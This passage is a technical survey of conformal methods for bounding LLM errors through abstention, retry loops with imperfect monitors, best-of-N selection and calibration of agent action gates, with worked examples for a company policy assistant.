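In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to language models that can answer "I don't know." Their system samples several answers to a question, has the model judge how similar they are, and abstains when agreement is too low. The loss is the released-and-wrong loss used above. They report that the method kept hallucinations within its bound on several question-answering datasets. It abstained much less often than methods using token-probability scores when answers were long, and about as often when they were short.

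Sampling several answers multiplies the computation needed, so Chen and Li built a version that needs only one. They worked with models that must solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. When a model uses up its reasoning allowance, the system makes it stop and answer, which produces more correct answers but also many more wrong ones. The score is the average surprise of the most surprising tenth of the answer's tokens, so length no longer inflates it.

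Chen and Li set a target of 6.5% for the released-and-wrong rate. The rule allowed 18 wrong releases among 300 calibration problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. On 300 new problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the gate reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8% and correct answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. Chen and Li tested 36 combinations of model, token limit and target, and the measured rate was within the target in 28. Some misses are expected because the guarantee holds only on average. When they repeated the split into calibration and test problems 2,000 times for one model, the average rate was 6.3% on Omni-MATH and 6.4% on the other benchmark, DAPO.

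These results look much worse when measured as selective risk. On Omni-MATH, the gate answered only 22.5% of problems, and about 26% of those answers were wrong. When Chen and Li used Learn then Test to certify selective risk directly, they obtained certificates in 49 of 72 cases on DAPO but in only three of 72 on Omni-MATH, all three at a target of 30%.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies learn then test to models that describe images. The system breaks a description into separate claims and prompts the same model to say whether each one is true. It deletes claims for which the probability of "Yes" is too low, and abstains if none remain. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, or zero if the system abstains. This loss is not monotone, since deleting a true claim raises the share of false ones.

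Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested each threshold at a 10% target with 90% confidence, using 400 calibration images. They corrected for testing up to 20,000 thresholds at once, which raised the level they could guarantee to 17%. Testing thresholds in a sequence chosen beforehand would have kept it at 10%, though the testing might have stopped at a stricter threshold.

The table compares results from both papers. The last column divides the measured loss by the share of cases the system answered. In Chen and Li's results, abstentions include problems on which the model produced no usable answer.

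| Experiment | Bound | Measured loss | Abstention | Error when the system answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Li: Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH | 6.5% | 5.8% | 77.5% | 25.9% |
| Chen and Li: Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 6.5% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 17.3% |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5, everyday scenes | 17% | 5.4% | 25% | 7.2% |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-8B, everyday scenes | 17% | 3.6% | 0% | 3.6% |
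| Atabuzzaman and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5, invoices | 17% | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues take their bound to mean that at least 83% of retained claims are true on average, which is right only if an abstention counts as a perfectly accurate description. One of their comparison scores, based on token probabilities, was no better than chance at detecting false claims about invoices. The gate that used this score abstained on 92% of images and had a measured loss of 7.0%, well within the bound. All of that loss came from the other 8% of images, so on average almost nine in ten of the claims retained for each of those images were false.

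They also tested the effect of random labelling mistakes by flipping 15% of the calibration labels. Abstention on everyday scenes with LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25% to 77%, and the loss fell to almost zero. Random flips make a mostly accurate set of claims look worse than it is, so the procedure chooses a stricter threshold. Systematic labelling mistakes can have the opposite effect, as in the database experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the true error rate was about twice the target.

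In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fix the share of questions the model answers rather than its error rate. They sort the calibration scores and set the threshold so that the model answers, for example, 80% of questions. The score is computed from the model's activations and reflects how strongly the answer was shaped by the layers thought to store factual knowledge. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, which was higher than with any other score they tried. The resulting 25% error rate is too high for an operator with a 5% target, although it may be a clear improvement over answering every question.

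Xu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the accuracy of released answers, but it ignores sampling error because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. For the policy assistant's 800 released answers, 774 of them correct, their formula gives an upper bound on selective risk of about 3.5%, whereas the exact binomial bound is 4.5%.

### What a weak score costs

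A low target error rate can be impossible to achieve if the score gives many right and wrong answers the same value. This happens with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time.

Suppose the policy assistant used this score, all the samples agreed on 600 of the 1,000 requests, and 36 of those 600 answers were wrong. The strictest gate that releases anything would release all 600, with a selective risk of 6%. To meet a 5% target for selective risk, the assistant would have to answer nothing or also release answers on which the samples disagree, which are usually less reliable. The released-and-wrong rate would be 3.6%, which is below 5%.

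*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in small open models. With Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, many answers, both correct and wrong, had zero entropy. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based gates could not bring selective risk below 15% without abstaining on nearly everything.

Phillips and colleagues then combined entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. They set thresholds for selective-risk targets from 5% to 30% and averaged the difference between each target and the error rate on new questions. Each threshold was the loosest that met its target on the calibration set, so none of these gates had a formal guarantee. With Gemma-3-4B on trivia questions, adding the probe reduced the average difference from 21.5 percentage points to 5.7,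 although AUROC rose only from 0.752 to 0.785.

The probe did not help everywhere. For Qwen3-4B on the same trivia questions, it raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but increased the average difference from 4.5 points to 7.7. On a harder set of medical questions, of which Ministral-8B answered only 23% correctly, adding the probe increased the difference from 19.6 points to 53.2. Each setting had only about 150 calibration questions and 150 test questions, so chance could explain changes of a few points, but not the increase on the medical questions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right.

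## How retrying changes the error rate

The company's certified gate withholds answers to 20% of requests, and more than half of the drafts it withholds are correct. Instead of abstaining, the gate could resample until a draft passes or the attempts run out. Employees would get more answers, but each new draft would be another chance for a wrong answer to pass the monitor.

### The success formula

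For a single request, let $p$ be the probability that a draft is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the monitor accepts a correct draft, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In the earlier terms, $f$ is the missed detection rate and $1-\tau$ is the false alarm rate. A draft is both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $w=f(1-p)$. The monitor accepts a draft with probability $s=a+w$.

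Assume for now that each draft is independent of the earlier ones. To release a correct answer on attempt $r$, the gate has to reject $r-1$ drafts, which has probability $(1-s)^{r-1}$, and then accept a correct one. Summing over up to $N$ attempts gives

$$P(\text{correct release})=\sum_{r=1}^{N}(1-s)^{r-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The same sum with $w$ in place of $a$ gives the wrong releases:

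$$P(\text{wrong release})=\frac{w}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The gate abstains in the remaining $(1-s)^N$ of cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the first formula for a system that draws all $N$ drafts and releases a random accepted one. This system has the same error rate as one that stops at the first acceptance. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the second formula.

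Both formulas contain the probability that the gate releases anything, $1-(1-s)^N$. More attempts push this towards 1 but leave $a/s$ and $w/s$ unchanged. Selective risk therefore doesn't depend on the number of attempts, while the released-and-wrong rate rises towards selective risk as attempts are added. Iyengar calls $a/s$ the precision ceiling because the share of requests that end in a correct answer cannot exceed it.

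The table applies the formulas to a monitor that accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones ($\tau=0.9$, $f=0.1$).

| Attempts allowed | Correct release, p = 0.3 | Wrong release, p = 0.3 | Correct release, p = 0.02 | Wrong release, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 18.0% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 20.3% | 11.0% | 59.9% |
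| No limit | 79.4% | 20.6% | 15.5% | 84.5% |

At $p=0.3$, about 79% of released answers are correct whatever the retry limit, but allowing unlimited retries raises the share of requests that receive a wrong answer from 7% to 21%. At $p=0.02$, only about 16% of the answers released with the same monitor are correct.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by $\tau/f$, which here is 9. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. Lowering selective risk to 5% with $\tau$ still at 0.9 would require the monitor to accept at most 2% of wrong drafts at $p=0.3$, and at most 0.1% at $p=0.02$.

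Retrying also takes more drafts when the acceptance rate is low. A loop with no limit needs $1/s$ drafts on average, which is about three at $p=0.3$ and nearly nine at $p=0.02$. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive an exact law for the resources that retrying uses and the error among accepted answers when an AI agent's verifier is imperfect.

A single retry may push the policy assistant's error rate above the target. The gate that released 48 wrong answers per 1,000 requests accepted 95% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones. If every question were equally hard, with $p=0.88$, a second attempt would raise the released-and-wrong rate from 4.8% to 5.4%. The company calibrated on one draft per request, so its 5% guarantee doesn't cover the retry loop. To extend the guarantee, the company would have to calibrate the loop as a whole.

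### Why late acceptances are more suspect

The formulas hold for one request with a known $p$, but a gate handles a mixture of easy and hard requests and cannot tell them apart directly. Each rejection makes it more likely that the request is hard. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with $p=0.3$, and half are hard, with $p=0.02$, and the monitor is the one from the table. Most easy requests leave the loop early, so after nine rejections, hard requests make up 93% of those still without an answer. A draft that passes on the first attempt is wrong 37% of the time, and one that passes on the tenth is wrong 73% of the time, even though the monitor's accuracy has not changed.

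The effect can be much larger for the policy assistant. Suppose its 12% error rate comes from 120 questions in every 1,000 that it always gets wrong, perhaps because a policy document is out of date, and it always gets the other 880 right. Suppose also that the monitor judges each new draft independently.

| Attempt | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
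| First | 836 | 48 | 5% |
| Second | 42 | 29 | 41% |
| Third | 2 | 17 | 89% |

After three attempts the released-and-wrong rate is 9.4%, and with no limit it would reach 12%, the same as with no monitor. The first row matches the one the company measured in its test of 1,000 requests. The company therefore can't determine from labels on first drafts whether unlimited retries would produce 5.4% wrong releases or 12%.

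Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that an answer accepted after more rejections is more likely to be wrong, provided the monitor accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones. They start by treating every value of $p$, the probability that an attempt is correct, as equally likely between 0 and 1. A rejection is more probable when $p$ is small, so each rejection makes smaller values of $p$ more likely. The smaller $p$ is, the more likely an accepted answer is to be wrong.

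They also measured the effect using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A program accepted solutions whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. They rejected 28% when the program had accepted one of the first two attempts and rejected the other. The share rose to 35% when the program first accepted a solution on the third or fourth attempt, and to 49% when it first did so on the fifth to eighth. With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the first increase but is unlikely to explain the rise from 28% to 49%. The rejection rates of two language models used as judges were lower but followed the same trend, rising from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other.

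These percentages are high partly because solutions with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning also counted as false positives. A gate that checks only the final answer would have lower rates. Rao and colleagues also left out problems on which the program accepted both of the first two solutions, and those problems are probably the easiest.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had earlier found the same pattern in programming, where a model can keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the standard tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the monitor and a much longer set, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, leaving harder tasks for later attempts. The rise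 was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference they could not explain.

They also found that weaker models have lower precision ceilings. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because GPT-4o's first programs were correct more often than the weaker models' accepted ones.

### Correlated drafts and correlated checks

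Treating drafts as independent with the same average $p$ overstates the benefit of retrying. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. Using the solve rate of each problem, Iyengar calculated 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

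When one of the samples is correct, the system still has to identify it. Coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, reached 98% on these problems as the number of samples grew. The accuracy of majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43%.

Drawing the next answer from a different model helps less than one might expect. Solve rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across 128 MATH problems, and on 38 of them, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points to coverage, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

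Changing models also changes $f$. On HumanEval, the standard tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, since GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. If a gate's monitor gives a numerical score, re-tuning the threshold for each model can remove much of this difference. When Iyengar set thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, reward models (models trained to score answers) no longer systematically favoured the stronger model's wrong answers.

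A system can also check each draft several times and accept it only if most checks do. This works if the checks make independent mistakes, but a monitor that accepts a plausible wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single check then accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks accepts about 60%, because it accepts nearly every answer that has a better than even chance of passing a single check.

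Accepting more wrong answers does not settle the matter, since a majority vote may accept more correct ones too. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ checks accepts. Iyengar proves that $k$ checks lower the precision ceiling, compared with one, exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Whether this happens depends on the task. Iyengar tested majority votes drawn from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

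| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine checks relative to one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine checks relative to one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which nine checks changed the ceiling | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Change in correct submissions, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so adding votes mostly confirmed the mistake. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that rank their own answers. More computation made the rankings more stable, but some wrong answers still scored above correct ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeating a check can drive its error towards zero if the repetitions are independent and every right answer is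 clearly more likely to pass than any wrong one. Agreement among repeated calls to a learned judge is not evidence that the judge meets these conditions.

### Releasing the highest-scoring answer

A system can also draw $N$ drafts and release the one its monitor rates best, instead of stopping at the first draft the monitor accepts. This method is called best-of-N. Studies of it usually score drafts on quality instead of risk, so "highest-scoring" here means the draft the monitor rates best, which for the policy assistant would be the one with the lowest risk score.

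If the highest-scoring draft must still pass the threshold, best-of-N answers exactly the same requests as the retry loop, because the best draft passes whenever any draft does. The two methods differ only in which accepted draft they return, and choosing among accepted drafts cannot help on a request that the model always gets wrong. With $f=0.1$, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten wrong drafts passes. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) likewise concludes that false acceptances on hard prompts become more likely as $N$ grows, as long as $N$ is too small for the drafts to include a good one.

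When the drafts include both correct and wrong answers, the first accepted one is correct with probability $a/s$, an average over everything above the threshold. The best-of-N winner comes from the extreme top of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write $Q(u)$ for the probability that a draft is correct when its score exceeds a share $u$ of the scores for that prompt. The highest of $N$ drafts falls at $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the accuracy of best-of-N is

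$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

At $N=64$, nearly half of all winning drafts come from the top 1% of scores. A monitor can rank drafts well overall and still be unreliable within that 1%, because AUROC barely reflects errors there.

When a system keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts, the effect of adding more drafts depends on how often the monitor makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues model a score as the draft's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score usually reflects real quality, and more drafts keep helping. With Laplace errors, for which large values are more common, accuracy levels off. With still heavier tails, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the chosen draft ends up no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the monitor's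 errors vary most on bad drafts, even when those errors are normally distributed.

Such failures were uncommon in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. All six involved the programming benchmark MBPP+. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selecting from any number of answers reduced accuracy, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 reduced it by 7.6 to 17.1 points compared with a single random answer.

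An operator can use labelled answers to check for this problem. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to check the top scores and set a maximum $N$ where those scores looked bad. On the other half, the limit improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by less than one point across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the check of the top scores. Neither method can justify a larger $N$ than the operator has tested, because a fault in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until $N$ approaches 1,000.

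Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that releasing the first accepted answer is more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of computation, and that the two rules converge to the same accuracy as computation grows. This convergence requires the first-accepted rule to use a stricter threshold as the budget grows, because with a fixed threshold its accuracy among released answers stays at $a/s$. They also show that results with a large budget generally cannot be predicted from results with a small one.

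Iyengar's comparison on real monitors gave mixed results. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, was right for 86 to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for answers that judges had accepted. On GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring answer was right for only about 43% of problems, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call.

### When retrying still pays

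Retrying can make up for false alarms but not for missed detections. If the monitor rejects a correct draft, the model may well produce another correct one, but the loop ends once a wrong draft passes. The monitor should therefore use a stricter threshold when the system can retry.

Suppose a stricter threshold makes the monitor accept 60% of correct drafts instead of 90%, and 2% of wrong ones instead of 10%. At $p=0.3$, ten attempts with the stricter threshold release a correct answer on 82% of requests and a wrong one on 6.4%. This is better on both counts than a single attempt with the original threshold, which gives 27% and 7%. At $p=0.02$, ten attempts with the stricter threshold give 10% correct and 17% wrong, compared with 1.8% and 9.8% for the single attempt, so even a strict monitor needs a limit on attempts if some requests are this hard. Unlimited retries are safe only if the monitor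 never accepts a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker.

Iyengar found the same relation between retries and strictness in a test on software repairs. With one attempt per issue, filtering repairs with a language-model monitor reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct repairs and there were no further attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labelled sample to choose the threshold, applied no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter filter for four or more.

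Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured how a monitor's two kinds of error affect a system that shares retries among many hard problems. The simulation averaged 16 attempts per problem and compared trying every unsolved problem in turn with favouring problems that a related model had solved in the past. The second method's advantage persisted when the monitor rejected 20% of correct answers. It shrank by about 40% when the monitor accepted 2% of wrong answers and almost disappeared at 5%. At that rate, 16 attempts at an impossible problem end in an accepted wrong answer 56% of the time.

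Many learned monitors are far too inaccurate for this. On GPQA questions that the model answered correctly less than 20% of the time, the nine reward models Bae tested had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, which is about chance.

Stopping at the first acceptance at least saves computation. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, it matched the success rate of making a fixed number of attempts while using 5 to 25% less of the budget. Applying the saved computation to problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

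How many attempts to allow depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If one wrong release does $C$ times as much harm as a correct release does good, another attempt is worth making, ignoring its computing cost, only when

$$C<\frac{a}{w}=\frac{\tau p}{f(1-p)} .$$

With the original monitor, the right-hand side is 3.9 at $p=0.3$ and 0.18 at $p=0.02$. If all requests were equally hard, the comparison would come out the same on every attempt, and the best limit on attempts would be either zero or infinity. When difficulty varies, each rejection lowers the estimate of $p$, so a limit in between can be best. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, assigning no penalty to computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models. At high enough penalties, it was zero.

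In the policy assistant's table, the second attempt adds 42 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, and the third adds 2 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. The company should allow two attempts if a wrong answer about leave does as much harm as a correct one does good, but only one attempt if a wrong answer does twice as much harm.

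## Calibrating a retry loop as a whole

To extend its 5% guarantee to retries, the company has to treat the retry loop as a single system. It freezes everything that affects the outcome: the model and its sampling settings, the monitor, the threshold, the limit on attempts, and the fallback for requests that run out of attempts. It then runs the whole loop on each of its 1,000 calibration requests and labels each result as a correct release, a wrong release or an abstention.

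The rank argument now applies to episodes, each a full run of the loop, instead of single answers. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, and they are if the requests are exchangeable and the loop treats every request alike. Drafts within an episode can depend on one another in any way. Answers accepted late in an episode are still more suspect than those accepted early, but the measured error rate includes them because they occur in the same proportion in the calibration episodes as they will in new ones.

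The test for one frozen loop is the same as for single drafts. For 95% confidence, at most 38 of the 1,000 independent episodes may end in a wrong release.

If the loop fails the test, the company can try other thresholds and limits without running the model again for each one, provided a rejection leaves the next prompt unchanged. It can draw three drafts for every request, score and label them all, and use them to work out what the loop would have released at any threshold and any limit up to three attempts. This takes as many as 3,000 labels instead of 1,000.

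### Why a stricter threshold can cause an error

Suppose the model's first draft for a request is correct and scores 0.35, and its second is wrong and scores 0.25. The gate releases the earliest draft that scores below its threshold.

| Threshold | First draft (correct, 0.35) | Second draft (wrong, 0.25) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | released | never drawn | correct release |
| 0.30 | rejected | released | wrong release |
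| 0.20 | rejected | rejected | abstention |

Tightening the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Conformal risk control assumes this cannot happen, so the company cannot simply pick the highest threshold with at most 49 wrong releases.

Two simple designs avoid the problem. In one, the company fixes the threshold in advance and calibrates only the limit on attempts. If the fallback is to abstain, raising the limit can only turn abstentions into releases, so the loss never falls as the limit rises and conformal risk control applies. For the same reason, a guarantee calibrated for three attempts still holds if the company later cuts the limit to two.

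The other design is best-of-N with a fixed N, where the system releases the best draft only if it passes the threshold. The threshold doesn't affect which draft the system keeps, so tightening it can only cause abstentions. The system has to generate N drafts for every request, including the easy ones. This design also doesn't improve the monitor. In the example, the system would keep the wrong draft and release it at both 0.40 and 0.30.

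### Testing combinations of threshold and limit

Learn then test doesn't need monotonicity, so the company can use it to choose a threshold and a limit together. Suppose a stricter threshold makes the monitor accept 80% of correct drafts and 15% of wrong ones, and the model always gets the same 120 questions wrong. The company decides, before looking at the labels, to test this threshold with one, two and then three attempts, followed by looser thresholds. The results might be:

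| Attempts at the stricter threshold | Correct releases | Wrong releases | Result (at most 38 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 704 | 18 | pass |
| 2 | 845 | 33 | pass |
| 3 | 873 | 46 | fail |

Testing stops at the first failure, so the company allows two attempts. The calibrated loop releases more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the company's original gate, which had a looser threshold and one attempt and released 836 correct answers and 48 wrong ones. If an average guarantee were enough, the company could fix the stricter threshold and apply conformal risk control to the limit on attempts, which would allow three because (46 + 1)/1,001 is 4.7%.

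Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, applied learn then test to a loop with three thresholds. The loop collects drafts into a set instead of releasing the first acceptable one:

1. Draw a draft from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gave it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to a draft already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or the loop has drawn 20 drafts. Otherwise draw again.

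An episode counts as an error if the set contains no acceptable answer. Three thresholds can produce thousands of combinations, too many to correct for. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the calibration data to select and rank promising combinations, then run the binomial test on them in that order using the rest of the data. From those that pass, they choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few unnecessary draws. If none passes, the method returns no sets.

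The cap on drafts limits which targets the loop can reach. Its error rate can't fall below the share of prompts for which all 20 drafts are unacceptable. If all the policy assistant's drafts were wrong for 12% of questions, no stopping rule could bring the error rate below 12%.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average error rate over 100 trials never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced answer sets less than half as large as those produced by drawing the same number of answers for every question. The guarantee still holds if the labelling rule sometimes rejects a good answer but never accepts a bad one, because the true error rate is then no higher than the measured one.

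### A good answer in the set or a good answer released

A guarantee that a set contains a good answer is much weaker than a guarantee about the answer a user receives.

Suppose every policy question were equally hard and 88% of drafts were correct. A set of two independent drafts would contain no correct answer for 1.4% of requests, which is the error rate by the set definition. An employee who picked one of the two at random would still get a wrong answer 12% of the time. Sets are useful when the reader can recognise the right answer, as a radiologist might when choosing between draft reports with the X-ray at hand, but an employee who asks how much leave carries over usually can't tell which draft is right.

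*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) also gives guarantees for sets of drafts, but it chooses the number of drafts and filters out bad ones in separate steps. The first step chooses the number of drafts. For each number $s$ up to a cap $M$, it counts the calibration questions for which none of the first $s$ drafts is acceptable, and computes an exact 95% upper bound on the true rate of such misses. It then picks the smallest $s$ whose bound is at most a target $\alpha$. If even $M$ drafts are not enough, the system abstains from the whole task at that target.

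SAFER then sets a threshold to remove unreliable drafts. It uses only the calibration questions that have an acceptable draft among the first $s$, and counts an error when the filter removes every acceptable one. Loosening the filter can only add drafts to the set, so this loss is monotone, and conformal risk control can hold it to a second target $\beta$. A set contains a good answer only if both stages succeed, which gives a combined error bound of

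$$1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)=\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta .$$

With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\beta$ = 10%, the bound is 14.5%. On trivia questions, the measured averages for five open models were between 12.5% and 13.8%. Wang and colleagues state the combined bound with 95% confidence, but conformal risk control bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets, so the filtering stage doesn't support that confidence level.

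SAFER improves on an earlier method, TRON, mainly by counting the questions a model never gets right, which TRON left out when it calibrated the number of drafts. With a 3% target and the OpenChat-3.5 model, TRON's error rate on new trivia questions was above 6%, while SAFER stayed within the target. SAFER's answer sets can still be large. For Llama-3.1-8B, filtering at $\beta$ = 10% reduced the average trivia set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. A gate that has to release one answer would need a way to choose among them, and SAFER's bound would not cover that choice.

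### A bound on the single released answer

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, bound the error of one released answer. Their ideal system draws answers until one passes the threshold, which amounts to sampling from the model's own answers restricted to those that pass. For some prompts no answer will ever pass, so they build in an exit: each draw has a small probability $\beta$ of being "I don't know", which always passes and counts as correct. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with SAFER's.)

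To calibrate the threshold, they draw $M$ answers for every calibration prompt and label them all. At threshold $t$, let $r_i(t)$ be the number of answers to prompt $i$ that pass and $w_i(t)$ the number of those that are wrong. The probability that the system releases a wrong answer is then

$$H_i(t)=\frac{(1-\beta)\,w_i(t)}{\beta M+(1-\beta)\,r_i(t)} .$$

$H$ can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the earlier request, the correct draft scores 0.35 and the wrong draft scores 0.25. If $\beta$ is 10%, both drafts pass at a threshold of 0.40 and $H$ is 45%. At 0.30, only the wrong draft passes and $H$ is 82%. At 0.20, neither passes and the system always abstains.

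The repair is to charge each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one:

$$\bar H_i(t)=\max_{t'\le t} H_i(t') .$$

In the example, the loss at 0.40 rises from 45% to 82%. This monotone envelope never understates the true loss and never rises as the gate gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies to it. The operator picks the highest $t$ for which the sum of the $n$ envelopes, plus 1, is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. The envelope can make the gate stricter than necessary, but Emmenegger and colleagues found that with 20 answers per prompt the original curve was already close to monotone and the envelope added little strictness.

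They tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B on short biographies and mathematics problems, counting a response as wrong if any claim in it was false. GPT-4o rated how much confidence each of the model's claims deserved, and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. The measured error rates stayed within the targets. The method's answers were more complete than those of an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished response, especially at strict targets, partly because it abstained on hard prompts. Since an abstention counts as correct, the bound applies to the rate of wrong releases across all prompts, not to the error rate among released responses (the selective risk). The share of released biographies that were free of errors was slightly lower than with the older method.

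For the exact guarantee to hold on a new prompt, the system must draw the same number $M$ of answers as in calibration, discard those that fail, and choose at random among the rest and the weighted "I don't know". An ordinary retry loop, which draws one answer at a time until one passes, has the guarantee only in the limit as $M$ grows.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested how much this matters by running such a loop with a cap of 50 attempts and a threshold calibrated on 20 answers per prompt. When they counted each prompt that ran out of attempts as a fully false answer, the error rate exceeded strict targets for small $\beta$ but stayed within them at $\beta$ = 10% and 20%. When the loop abstained on those prompts instead, the error rate stayed within the target for every $\beta$ they tried.

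The probability of reaching the cap explains much of the difference. If no real answer to a prompt can pass, the loop ends early only by drawing "I don't know". At $\beta$ = 10%, the probability of not drawing it in 50 attempts is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At $\beta$ = 1%, that probability is 61%, so the fallback decides the outcome for most such prompts. Abstaining when attempts run out adds no wrong answers, but an operator who instead releases the best rejected draft, or an answer from a weaker model, has to include that answer's errors in the calibration.

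### Replaying logged agent episodes

A gate on an AI agent's actions often stops at the first action it rejects and hands the task to a person. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates such a gate from logs of the agent running without one. For each candidate threshold, a program replays every logged episode up to the first action the gate would have rejected and checks whether any harm had occurred by then. Harm means any event on a list fixed in advance, such as private data reaching an outgoing email.

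The loss here is monotone because a looser threshold lets the agent continue for longer, and any harm counts toward the loss even if the agent later repairs it. Conformal risk control therefore applies directly to whole episodes, however strongly the steps within each episode depend on one another.

Replay works only if the gate doesn't affect the agent before stopping the task. As Yu and colleagues point out, a warning, an edited prompt or a retry can change what the agent does next, and the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after that intervention. The operator then has to collect new episodes with the gate running. Similarly, stored drafts are enough for the policy assistant if the loop draws again from the same prompt, but not if the loop adds the monitor's reason for rejecting the last draft to the prompt.

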